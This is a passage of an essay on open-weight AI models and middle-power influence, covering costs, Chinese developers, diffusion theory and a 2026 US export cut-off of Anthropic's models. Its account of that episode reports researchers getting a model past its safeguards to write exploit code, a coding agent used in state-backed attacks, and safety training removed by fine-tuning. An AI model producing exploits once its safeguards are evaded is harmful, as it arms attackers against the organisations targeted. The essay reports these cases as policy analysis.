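# Open-weight AI and the question of who holds power over advanced AI

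## Open-weight models, the frontier and the states in between

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest ones now come from China. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, by an average of four months on the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI. Governments without a leading AI company have therefore had to work out how much these freely available models are worth to them.

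### What a developer gives away

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets them by training the model to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of examples, adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. The resulting weights hold everything the model has learned and are stored in one file. The file for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released publicly on 4 November 2026, holds 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to a Vietnamese news report, CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Running the model takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors, which is feasible for a university or a ministry but not for a household.

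The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places models on a scale by how much access their developers give outsiders. Google's Flamingo is at one end, since no outsider can use it. Next come models that people reach through an app, such as the image generator Midjourney, and models that other programs can call over an interface, such as Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI also lets customers adjust GPT-5 through its service. In all these cases the weights stay on the developer's machines. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight, meaning that their weights are public but their training data and training code are private. Only a few projects also publish their data and code.

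Companies and newspapers often call all of this "open source", which overstates how open it is. Open-source software is software that others can inspect in full, rebuild and redistribute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that someone who holds only a model's weights can run and alter it but cannot reproduce it from scratch. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026), an article in the Chinese state press, acknowledges that "open source" for AI models mainly means open weights.

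Licences also vary. In 2024 Alibaba restricted some versions of its Qwen 2.5 model to research use, and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025 both companies released stronger models under standard permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Moonshot still requires very large operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro to reach a separate agreement with the company. CafeF cites one source that puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue. Such terms may have little effect. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

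### What the developer can no longer do

A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, cut off a customer, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers over the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

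Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, but a person who holds the weights can also train that behaviour out again with modest effort. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless. Developers can still act before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data works about ten times better against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. Because copies cross borders as easily as any other file, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

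Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model gains the control that its developer loses. A health ministry with the model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records abroad, and no foreign company can switch the model off. But the ministry still needs chips to run the model, and it has no right to the next version.

### What training, fine-tuning and inference cost

"Building AI" covers three kinds of spending that differ by orders of magnitude. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its skills or behaviour, costs a small fraction of that. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, is cheap per request, but the cost continues for as long as the model is in use.

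*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision guide for governments, compiles computing hours that show a clear gap between training a model and adapting one. The last column below multiplies those hours by $2, the hourly rental price of a graphics processor (GPU) that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts. The chips differ between rows, so the results give only the order of magnitude.

| Model | What the hours paid for | GPU hours | At $2 an hour |
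| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | Full training, about 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million | about $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Full training, 14.8 trillion tokens | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| MiniMax-M1 (China) | Reinforcement learning stage only | about 258,000 | about $0.5 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B (Southeast Asia) | Adapting Meta's Llama to regional languages | about 76,000 | about $150,000 |
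| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B (Southeast Asia) | Adapting a small Google model | 1,350 | about $2,700 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. Reinforcement learning here means rewarding a model for good answers after its main training. Apertus and the larger SEA-LION model have the same number of parameters, but the SEA-LION team started from Meta's weights and used roughly one-eightieth of the computing time. Its model also inherited whatever Meta had put into those weights.

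The programmer Simon Willison reported in October 2026 that inference with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own service cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a request that feeds in a 100,000-token report and gets back 10,000 tokens of analysis costs 30 cents. An agency that makes a million such requests a year pays $300,000, more than the larger SEA-LION team's computing bill in the table. If the agency ran the weights on its own hardware, it would pay for chips, electricity and engineers instead.

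### The frontier and the middle powers

The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given date, and the work that produces them. Lawmakers need something easier to measure than capability, so they tend to count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk.

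"Middle power" is a looser term, borrowed from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some writers on AI use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still matters as a market, a regional leader or a rule-maker. This definition includes Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil as well as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. All of them must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

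France and Canada are hard to classify. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release their own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count the two countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model above the Californian threshold as of 30 July 2026. A single large enough training run by Mistral would change that for France. Models below the threshold can still perform well. In December 2025, Mistral Large 3 was among the 25 top-scoring open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that all but one of the others were Chinese.

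### What DeepSeek released in January 2025

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On several benchmarks it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, and its licence allowed anyone to use, change and resell it. Like DeepSeek-V3, the general model the company had released a month earlier, R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computing.

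The training cost of about $5.6 million widely associated with R1 is for V3. DeepSeek-AI calculated it in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours (2.664 million) went into the main training run, which used 2,048 chips for under two months.

DeepSeek disclosed the main omission, which is that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the sum is hours multiplied by rent, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. A less obvious omission concerns the last stage, in which the engineers shaped the model's final behaviour for about $10,000. They did this partly by distillation, training V3 on the outputs of a stronger model from the R1 series, and the total excludes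 the cost of making that stronger model.

It was unfair to compare V3's $5.6 million with the whole development budget of an American laboratory, as most people did. Comparing training hours is fairer. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is still eleven times the hours DeepSeek reported for V3. Some people doubted that DeepSeek had reported its hours honestly, but the number is at least plausible. Standard formulas relating a model's size to the computing needed to train it give about 2.5 million hours for V3, by the calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). By the same calculation, V3 took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, under a third of the European threshold and about a thirty-fifth of the Californian one, so a rule based only on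 operations would have missed the model that alarmed legislators.

Until then, people could reasonably think that only a handful of firms could reach this level. Leading models cost enormous sums, and since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the most powerful training chips to China. DeepSeek got close with inferior chips and then gave the model away. Nvidia, whose valuation depended on growing demand for chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Specialists were less surprised. Meinhardt and colleagues note that analysts had been following the company and that researchers abroad already knew some of its methods. Many users did not care whether R1 was the best model available, because it was free, cheap to run and good enough.

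R1 showed that a well-run laboratory with a few thousand chips could follow the leaders closely, but it is weaker evidence on whether anyone can lead cheaply. OpenAI had already shown that a model like o1 was possible, and DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

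By December 2025 more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing capable models openly, and more have joined them since. Moonshot AI is at the front of this group. Its Kimi K3, whose weights it published on 27 July 2026, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in the story, but the American newsletter Interconnects also placed Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

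Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, which developers adapt more than any other. In July it promised to open the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, with its 4.1 Flash model, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, with GLM 5.3, also remain active. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, changed course in June 2025. In November 2026 it released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a raw model meant for developers to fine-tune. Tencent announced its Hy4 the same week and said the weights would come later, without giving a date. The companies themselves reported most of the scores for the November models.

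The list of open-weight developers is shorter outside China. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) mentions Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, another American company. The engineer Sebastian Raschka, who tracks such releases, also lists Amazon's Ergo, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Mistral is the main European developer. Meta's Llama, on which many Chinese laboratories built their first models, is no longer the leading open-weight model family. The best closed models are still American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points in late November 2026, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as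 models may fall behind*.

### The question, and three answers to it

A government in Nairobi, Seoul or Paris can now obtain, for the price of the hardware, a model that would have been the world's best at some point in the past year. The dispute is over whether this gives such a state real influence, through its control over deployment, the standards it sets and how fast its economy adopts the technology, or whether power and the gravest risks stay with the few who train the leading models.

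Some argue that power stays with whoever trains the leading models, no matter how many people can download older ones. Others argue that it goes to whoever puts AI to use, so wide adoption of good-enough models matters more than a lead of a few months. Still others advise middle powers to import the best models they can get and keep open-weight ones in reserve in case a supplier cuts them off.

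## The view that power stays with whoever trains the leading models

People who hold this view accept that open-weight models are good and spread quickly, but they doubt that a state gains much influence from such a model while it depends on someone else for the next one. As Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?*, "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier."

### Two countries hold most of the computing power

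Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, as Nolan (2026) reported in June in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool its capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but such a consortium could draw only on the remaining 10%.

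The cost of a leading model also rises each year, by a factor of two to three and a half according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that pace, a government that sets aside today's cost of a leading model but takes three years to get ready to train one will have between an eighth and a fortieth of the money it needs.

Europe's planned investment is small compared with private AI investment in the United States. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package that targets about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade, or about $49 billion a year, in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. It has not confirmed where the money will come from. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

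Better methods may not make up for having fewer chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the computing used for leading models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while the algorithmic improvements that all developers share made computing only 7.5 times more efficient. The computing needed to reach a given capability varies far more between individual developers, by up to 61 times, but the study finds that a developer's own know-how mostly helps it fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models and does much less to keep it ahead at the top. Epoch AI has also found that some advances help only in very large training runs, so publishing them benefits the company with the biggest cluster most.

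Some also hope that groups without a large data centre could train a model across many scattered machines. New methods reduce how much those machines have to communicate, but not the total computing required. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also predicts that the largest cloud companies will adopt any method that works better than their own.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

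Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year, as chips improve and engineers find more efficient algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, first circulated in 2023) explains why this doesn't necessarily shrink the leaders' advantage. It separates two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more performance from the money it has.

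An invented example shows the two effects together. Suppose the amount of training a dollar buys doubles each year. A follower spends $50 million a year. One leader spends $1 billion a year, and another starts at $1 billion and increases its spending 2.5-fold each year, a rate within Woodward and Rogoyski's range. Training a model to have a dangerous skill costs $400 million in the first year. The last three columns give what each budget buys, at first-year prices.

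| Year | Cost of the skill | Follower, $50 million | Leader, constant $1 billion | Leader, growing budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $400 million | $50 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $200 million | $100 million | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | $200 million | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $50 million | $400 million | $8 billion | $125 billion |

In year 3 the follower can afford the skill, which is the access effect. The leader with a constant budget still trains with 20 times as much computing power as the follower, and the leader with a growing budget with more than 300 times as much. The leaders are the first to have any new skills that appear at that scale.

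The example also shows a problem with the argument. With these numbers, the follower needs more than four years to reach the leaders' starting point, yet the best open-weight models are about four months behind. So either real followers spend far more than a twentieth of what the leaders spend, or they base part of their training on the leaders' results, or extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains.

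Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that extra computing yields smaller and smaller gains, at least when the measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Some error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. A leader that nears this minimum has little left to gain, while a follower on a fixed budget keeps getting closer to it as training gets cheaper. Eventually, even a company whose spending grows exponentially has little advantage.

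The gap between the leader and the follower may take a long time to become small, though. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing removes 30% of the remaining avoidable error. The gap between the growing leader and the follower in the table then widens from 37% to 43% of the follower's initial avoidable error in the first three years. By year 10 it has narrowed to 29%, but the leader's annual budget would by then be about $9.5 trillion. No company could pay that, so the leader would run out of money before the gap became small.

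*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up that shares authors with the earlier paper, finds that the long-run gap between leaders and followers also depends on how performance scales with computing power. Followers can catch up on a score with a ceiling, but may not on a measure without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. The convergence argument is therefore weakest for the open-ended abilities that governments worry about most.

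### In a contest, a model a few months old may not be enough

Having a better model than an opponent matters in cyber conflict because attackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first has the advantage. By contrast, a ministry that uses a model to translate tax forms gets the same benefit whether or not another country has a better one. Fortune (2026) reported that security teams wanted Anthropic's Mythos because they hoped to patch flaws before attackers had equally capable models. A defender whose model is four months behind an attacker's can expect to find flaws that the attacker could have found four months earlier.

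Progress in this field has been fast enough that a difference of months matters. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company network. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

British and American state evaluators jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers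 would get less out of them, but a government with privileged access might get the same results.

Most real attacks have needed much less than this. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which organisations can fix without a frontier model. They call the danger to states without access "prospective rather than immediate", and that seems right. Relying on a months-old model is a serious handicap against a capable state that hunts for unknown flaws, but a much smaller one against the attacks that most hospitals and companies face.

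### The June 2026 directive

For years, warnings that Washington might cut foreigners off from American AI were hypothetical. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of the largest closed models under export control and given eighteen close allies preferential access, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. By the spring of 2026, attitudes in Washington had changed. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models.

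A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

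After the government learned of the Amazon report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Such a letter imposes an export licence requirement on a single company, immediately and without public rulemaking. Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

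The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. After two weeks of tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, foreign users who lost access to the model under the directive could still get the ability that had caused the alarm from other models.

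Commerce had used is-informed letters before, to block sales of chips to China. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, noted that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He found the legal theory plausible on its face. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might count as such information. To justify a ban on all foreign use, however, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

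*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two grounds that Commerce gave in the letter. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for the second, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in every country.

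The Commerce Department had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the export rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the directive.

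Allied governments had no warning and, at first, no exemption. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. At the G7 summit in Evian the following week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed Washington's recognition of the danger of frontier models but called its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He urged Trump not to keep the most advanced AI for the United States, promised more money for the French industry, and explored a scheme for "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

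On 26 June, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model the public had used, remained unavailable. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

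Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce kept the right to bring the licences back. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

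The episode is the best evidence that depending on a foreign model is a real risk, but it also shows that the government with legal authority over the developer can hold the power. Anthropic had trained the models, and it lost control of them in an afternoon because of that government's decision. The government had trouble targeting its action, since American customers lost the models along with everyone else. Rozenshtein thought Washington had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model might shake confidence in the whole American industry.

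### Whether cut-offs drive customers away

The strongest objection to this view is that a producer weakens its position each time it uses its power. The United States once kept the ability to deny others GPS, its satellite navigation system, in a crisis. That possibility alone was enough for Europe, an ally for decades, to build Galileo. Russia revived its own system and China built another. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the controls had largely collapsed by 2000 because the software was easy to copy.

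Open-weight models make it even easier for countries to leave American suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn away from American AI, probably towards Chinese suppliers. Price is another reason to switch. Gordon (2026) reported that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A Peterson Institute analysis cited by Woodward and Rogoyski argues in its title that ad hoc American controls "could help China".

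Defenders of the view can answer that most of these customers would only be switching producers. Beijing could restrict the next generation of Chinese models, and the copies a state already holds will become outdated. For that reason, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as only one part of a wider strategy.

Building an alternative at home is also harder than the comparison with Galileo implies. A navigation system has a fairly fixed job, and Europe had caught up once its satellites did that job well. The cost of building a leading AI model at least doubles every year, so a country that has caught up must spend more the next year to keep up.

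This view holds only where the last few months of progress matter. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if the gap is a few percentage points, closing it may not justify an all-out race. She wants Europe to build smaller, more efficient models. In July the gap was far larger than that for breaking into software, but hospitals and ministries mostly use models for tasks much more like translating tax forms.

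## The view that power goes to whoever puts AI to use

Some people think a country becomes powerful by getting a new technology into ordinary workplaces, regardless of who invented it. A tax office, for example, gains much more from using a decent AI model well than from having the newest one. Open-weight models make it easier to put AI to use, since a government or company can start from a strong model without training one.

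### Ding's theory of how technology shifts power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a "leading sector", a fast-growing new industry whose profits it can keep for itself. Ding thinks the spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy matters more.

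Ding argues that a country needs many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors, because someone has to adapt a steam engine to a textile mill, or a computer to a bank, before it is useful there. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". Where it is good, firms in many industries adopt the technology sooner, and productivity grows faster across the economy. The difference may be small in any one year, but if a country grows one percentage point faster than its rival for forty years, its economy grows by almost half relative to the rival's.

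*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because machinery spread through many of its industries. Mechanics' institutes gave night lectures to working people, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

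One of the five, David Kang, doubted the Japanese case, arguing that Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was so much smaller. Ding replied that Japan's economy had reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65%. Japan's challenge was therefore real, though this doesn't rule out Kang's other explanation, that Japan avoided economic reforms it needed.

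The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a country that was good at inventing technology but poor at putting it to use. Ding describes the case in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major Soviet industry used technology as good, on average, as its American or Western European counterparts. Soviet productivity growth was slowing by the 1970s.

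### How Ding measures the ability to adopt

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that debates about China's rise concentrate on its capacity to produce new inventions, which is usually measured by patents, scientific papers and research budgets. He thinks analysts neglect what he calls diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread and use innovations. He assesses it with several indicators, including how many businesses use industrial robots, smart sensors and digital factories. On an international index of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States.

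For AI, Ding counts the universities that can train ordinary AI engineers, which he defines as those with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones qualified. China has about four times as many people, so the United States had more than twenty times as many qualifying universities per person. Ding concludes that China is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest.

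This count is a rough measure of adoption because it uses research papers to identify places that train practical engineers, and it leaves out people who learn on the job or teach themselves. It also predates the release of capable open-weight models, which let a small firm use AI that it could not have built.

Ding's essay also cites a figure that is more encouraging for countries without a leading developer. By one estimate, more than 90% of productivity improvements in high-income countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. But Ding also points out that inventing and adopting often go together. The inventor has a head start, and some of the know-how stays with the people who developed the technology. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights but not the experience of the engineers who trained it.

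### Building on a model that someone else trained

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (February 2026) applies similar reasoning to middle powers. The institute expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from deploying models, adapting them and building them into existing industries. It advises governments to take an existing open-weight model and pay for the people, data and tools needed to adapt, test and run it. A national model trained from scratch, it argues, would fall behind within months and would still run on foreign chips.

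The institute gives three reasons why the work around the model is becoming more valuable. Developers now gain an advantage through fine-tuning, testing and cheaper inference as well as through training. Small specialised models can do many valuable tasks. And AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, increasingly combine several models and tools, so it helps if a buyer can replace any one of them.

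Ukraine has taken this approach. It is fine-tuning Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, to build a national language model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, explains the choice in the institute's foreword: "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box." Ukraine already had much of what an AI system needs to be useful to citizens. Its government app, Diia, has more than 23 million users and offers digital documents, signatures and over 70 services, none of which a model from Google could have supplied. Ukraine still depends on Google or another developer for a better base model.

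The institute credits the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly to the testing systems, interfaces and developer tools around the model. This is good evidence that such tools matter, but it is also a problem for the institute's argument, because Anthropic trains one of the leading models as well as selling the tools. A frontier developer can earn money from both, so middle powers have no guarantee that the value created in deployment will go to them.

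### What a state gains by running the model itself

People who expect influence to come from use tend to mean control of deployment, technical standards or depth of adoption. Control of deployment means that a state decides where a model runs, who may use it, what data it processes and when to replace it. A state that had built its services on its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept them running when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. Such control makes a state harder to coerce but gives it no means of coercing others. How much it can control copies that other people run depends on its laws.

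The state also needs hardware. Engineers can round each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The weights then take up 1,400 gigabytes. The specialised processors that run such models, called accelerators, work fastest when the weights are in their own memory. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the state needs at least eight to hold the weights.

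Eight accelerators have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves 136 gigabytes once the model's weights are loaded. Much of that goes on the model's working memory for the text it is reading and writing. Suppose this takes 70 kilobytes per token, though the number varies greatly between models. A 100,000-token report then needs 7 gigabytes, and the machine can handle at most 19 such reports at once. A ministry with thousands of staff would need more machines or have to make people wait.

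The actual file is also larger than this calculation suggests. It is about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, which is slightly too large for eight 192-gigabyte accelerators. The ministry could buy accelerators with more memory or, since manufacturers commonly sell them in servers of eight, add a second server. Sixteen accelerators would cost about $280,000 a year at $2 an hour each, the rent DeepSeek assumed for chips with less than half as much memory. An agency that sends Moonshot a million long requests a year would pay about $300,000. At that scale, the ministry would save almost nothing by running the model itself and would also have to pay engineers, but it would not depend on Moonshot's service.

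Small models can run on a good laptop. A 9-billion-parameter model, the size of Southeast Asia's Gemma-based SEA-LION, takes up 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) found that independent groups that compress and repackage models now help determine which ones ordinary developers can use. Their evidence comes from download records on Hugging Face, where Kaffee works on EU policy.

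Running a model is also easier than knowing what is in it. Bornyakov argues that governments need to see inside the AI they use for defence and health care, and that open source makes this possible. Open-weight models allow this only in part. Engineers can test and retrain them but, as the Tony Blair Institute acknowledges, cannot audit them line by line like ordinary software. Kaffee and Longpre report that models whose developers disclosed something meaningful about the training data accounted for most downloads in 2022 but less than 40% in 2025.

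Ministries can also become dependent on a supplier gradually, without deciding to. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that proprietary interfaces, data formats and staff trained on one system accumulate until switching is too hard. A ministry that runs an open-weight model inside one company's cloud may therefore have less control than it thinks.

### Who sets the standards

Technical standards offer a different kind of influence, because they can affect what companies in other countries build. Some specify how systems connect. The Model Context Protocol, for example, gives AI models a common way to use outside tools and data, so a buyer can change models without rebuilding everything around them. Others specify how to test a model. A health regulator could decide what tests an AI system has to pass before hospitals may use it to look for cancer.

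The Tony Blair Institute wants governments to agree on such tests and then buy together. A developer might ignore the requirements of one small country, but it would have more reason to meet those of twenty countries with a joint contract. Shared tests would also let a company from one of those countries sell in all the others without seeking new approval in each. The institute thinks existing regulators should write the tests, because medical and financial authorities already know what counts as failure in their fields.

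This could work, but only if the countries agree and their combined market is large enough to matter to developers. The institute also cites evidence that quotas for government purchases of open-source software tend not to work, and it recommends deciding case by case.

Companies that release popular models set many standards without any formal agreement. Kaffee and Longpre argue that the most widely used open-weight models will determine which languages AI supports well and whose technical defaults everyone else follows. The Tony Blair Institute sees a similar risk in the products sold with the models. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Customers who choose the service for the free model may end up dependent on Huawei's cloud. Many popular models are Chinese, so a middle power that adopts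 them without helping to write the standards may gain useful software but lose some influence.

### How far AI has spread, and whether it raises output

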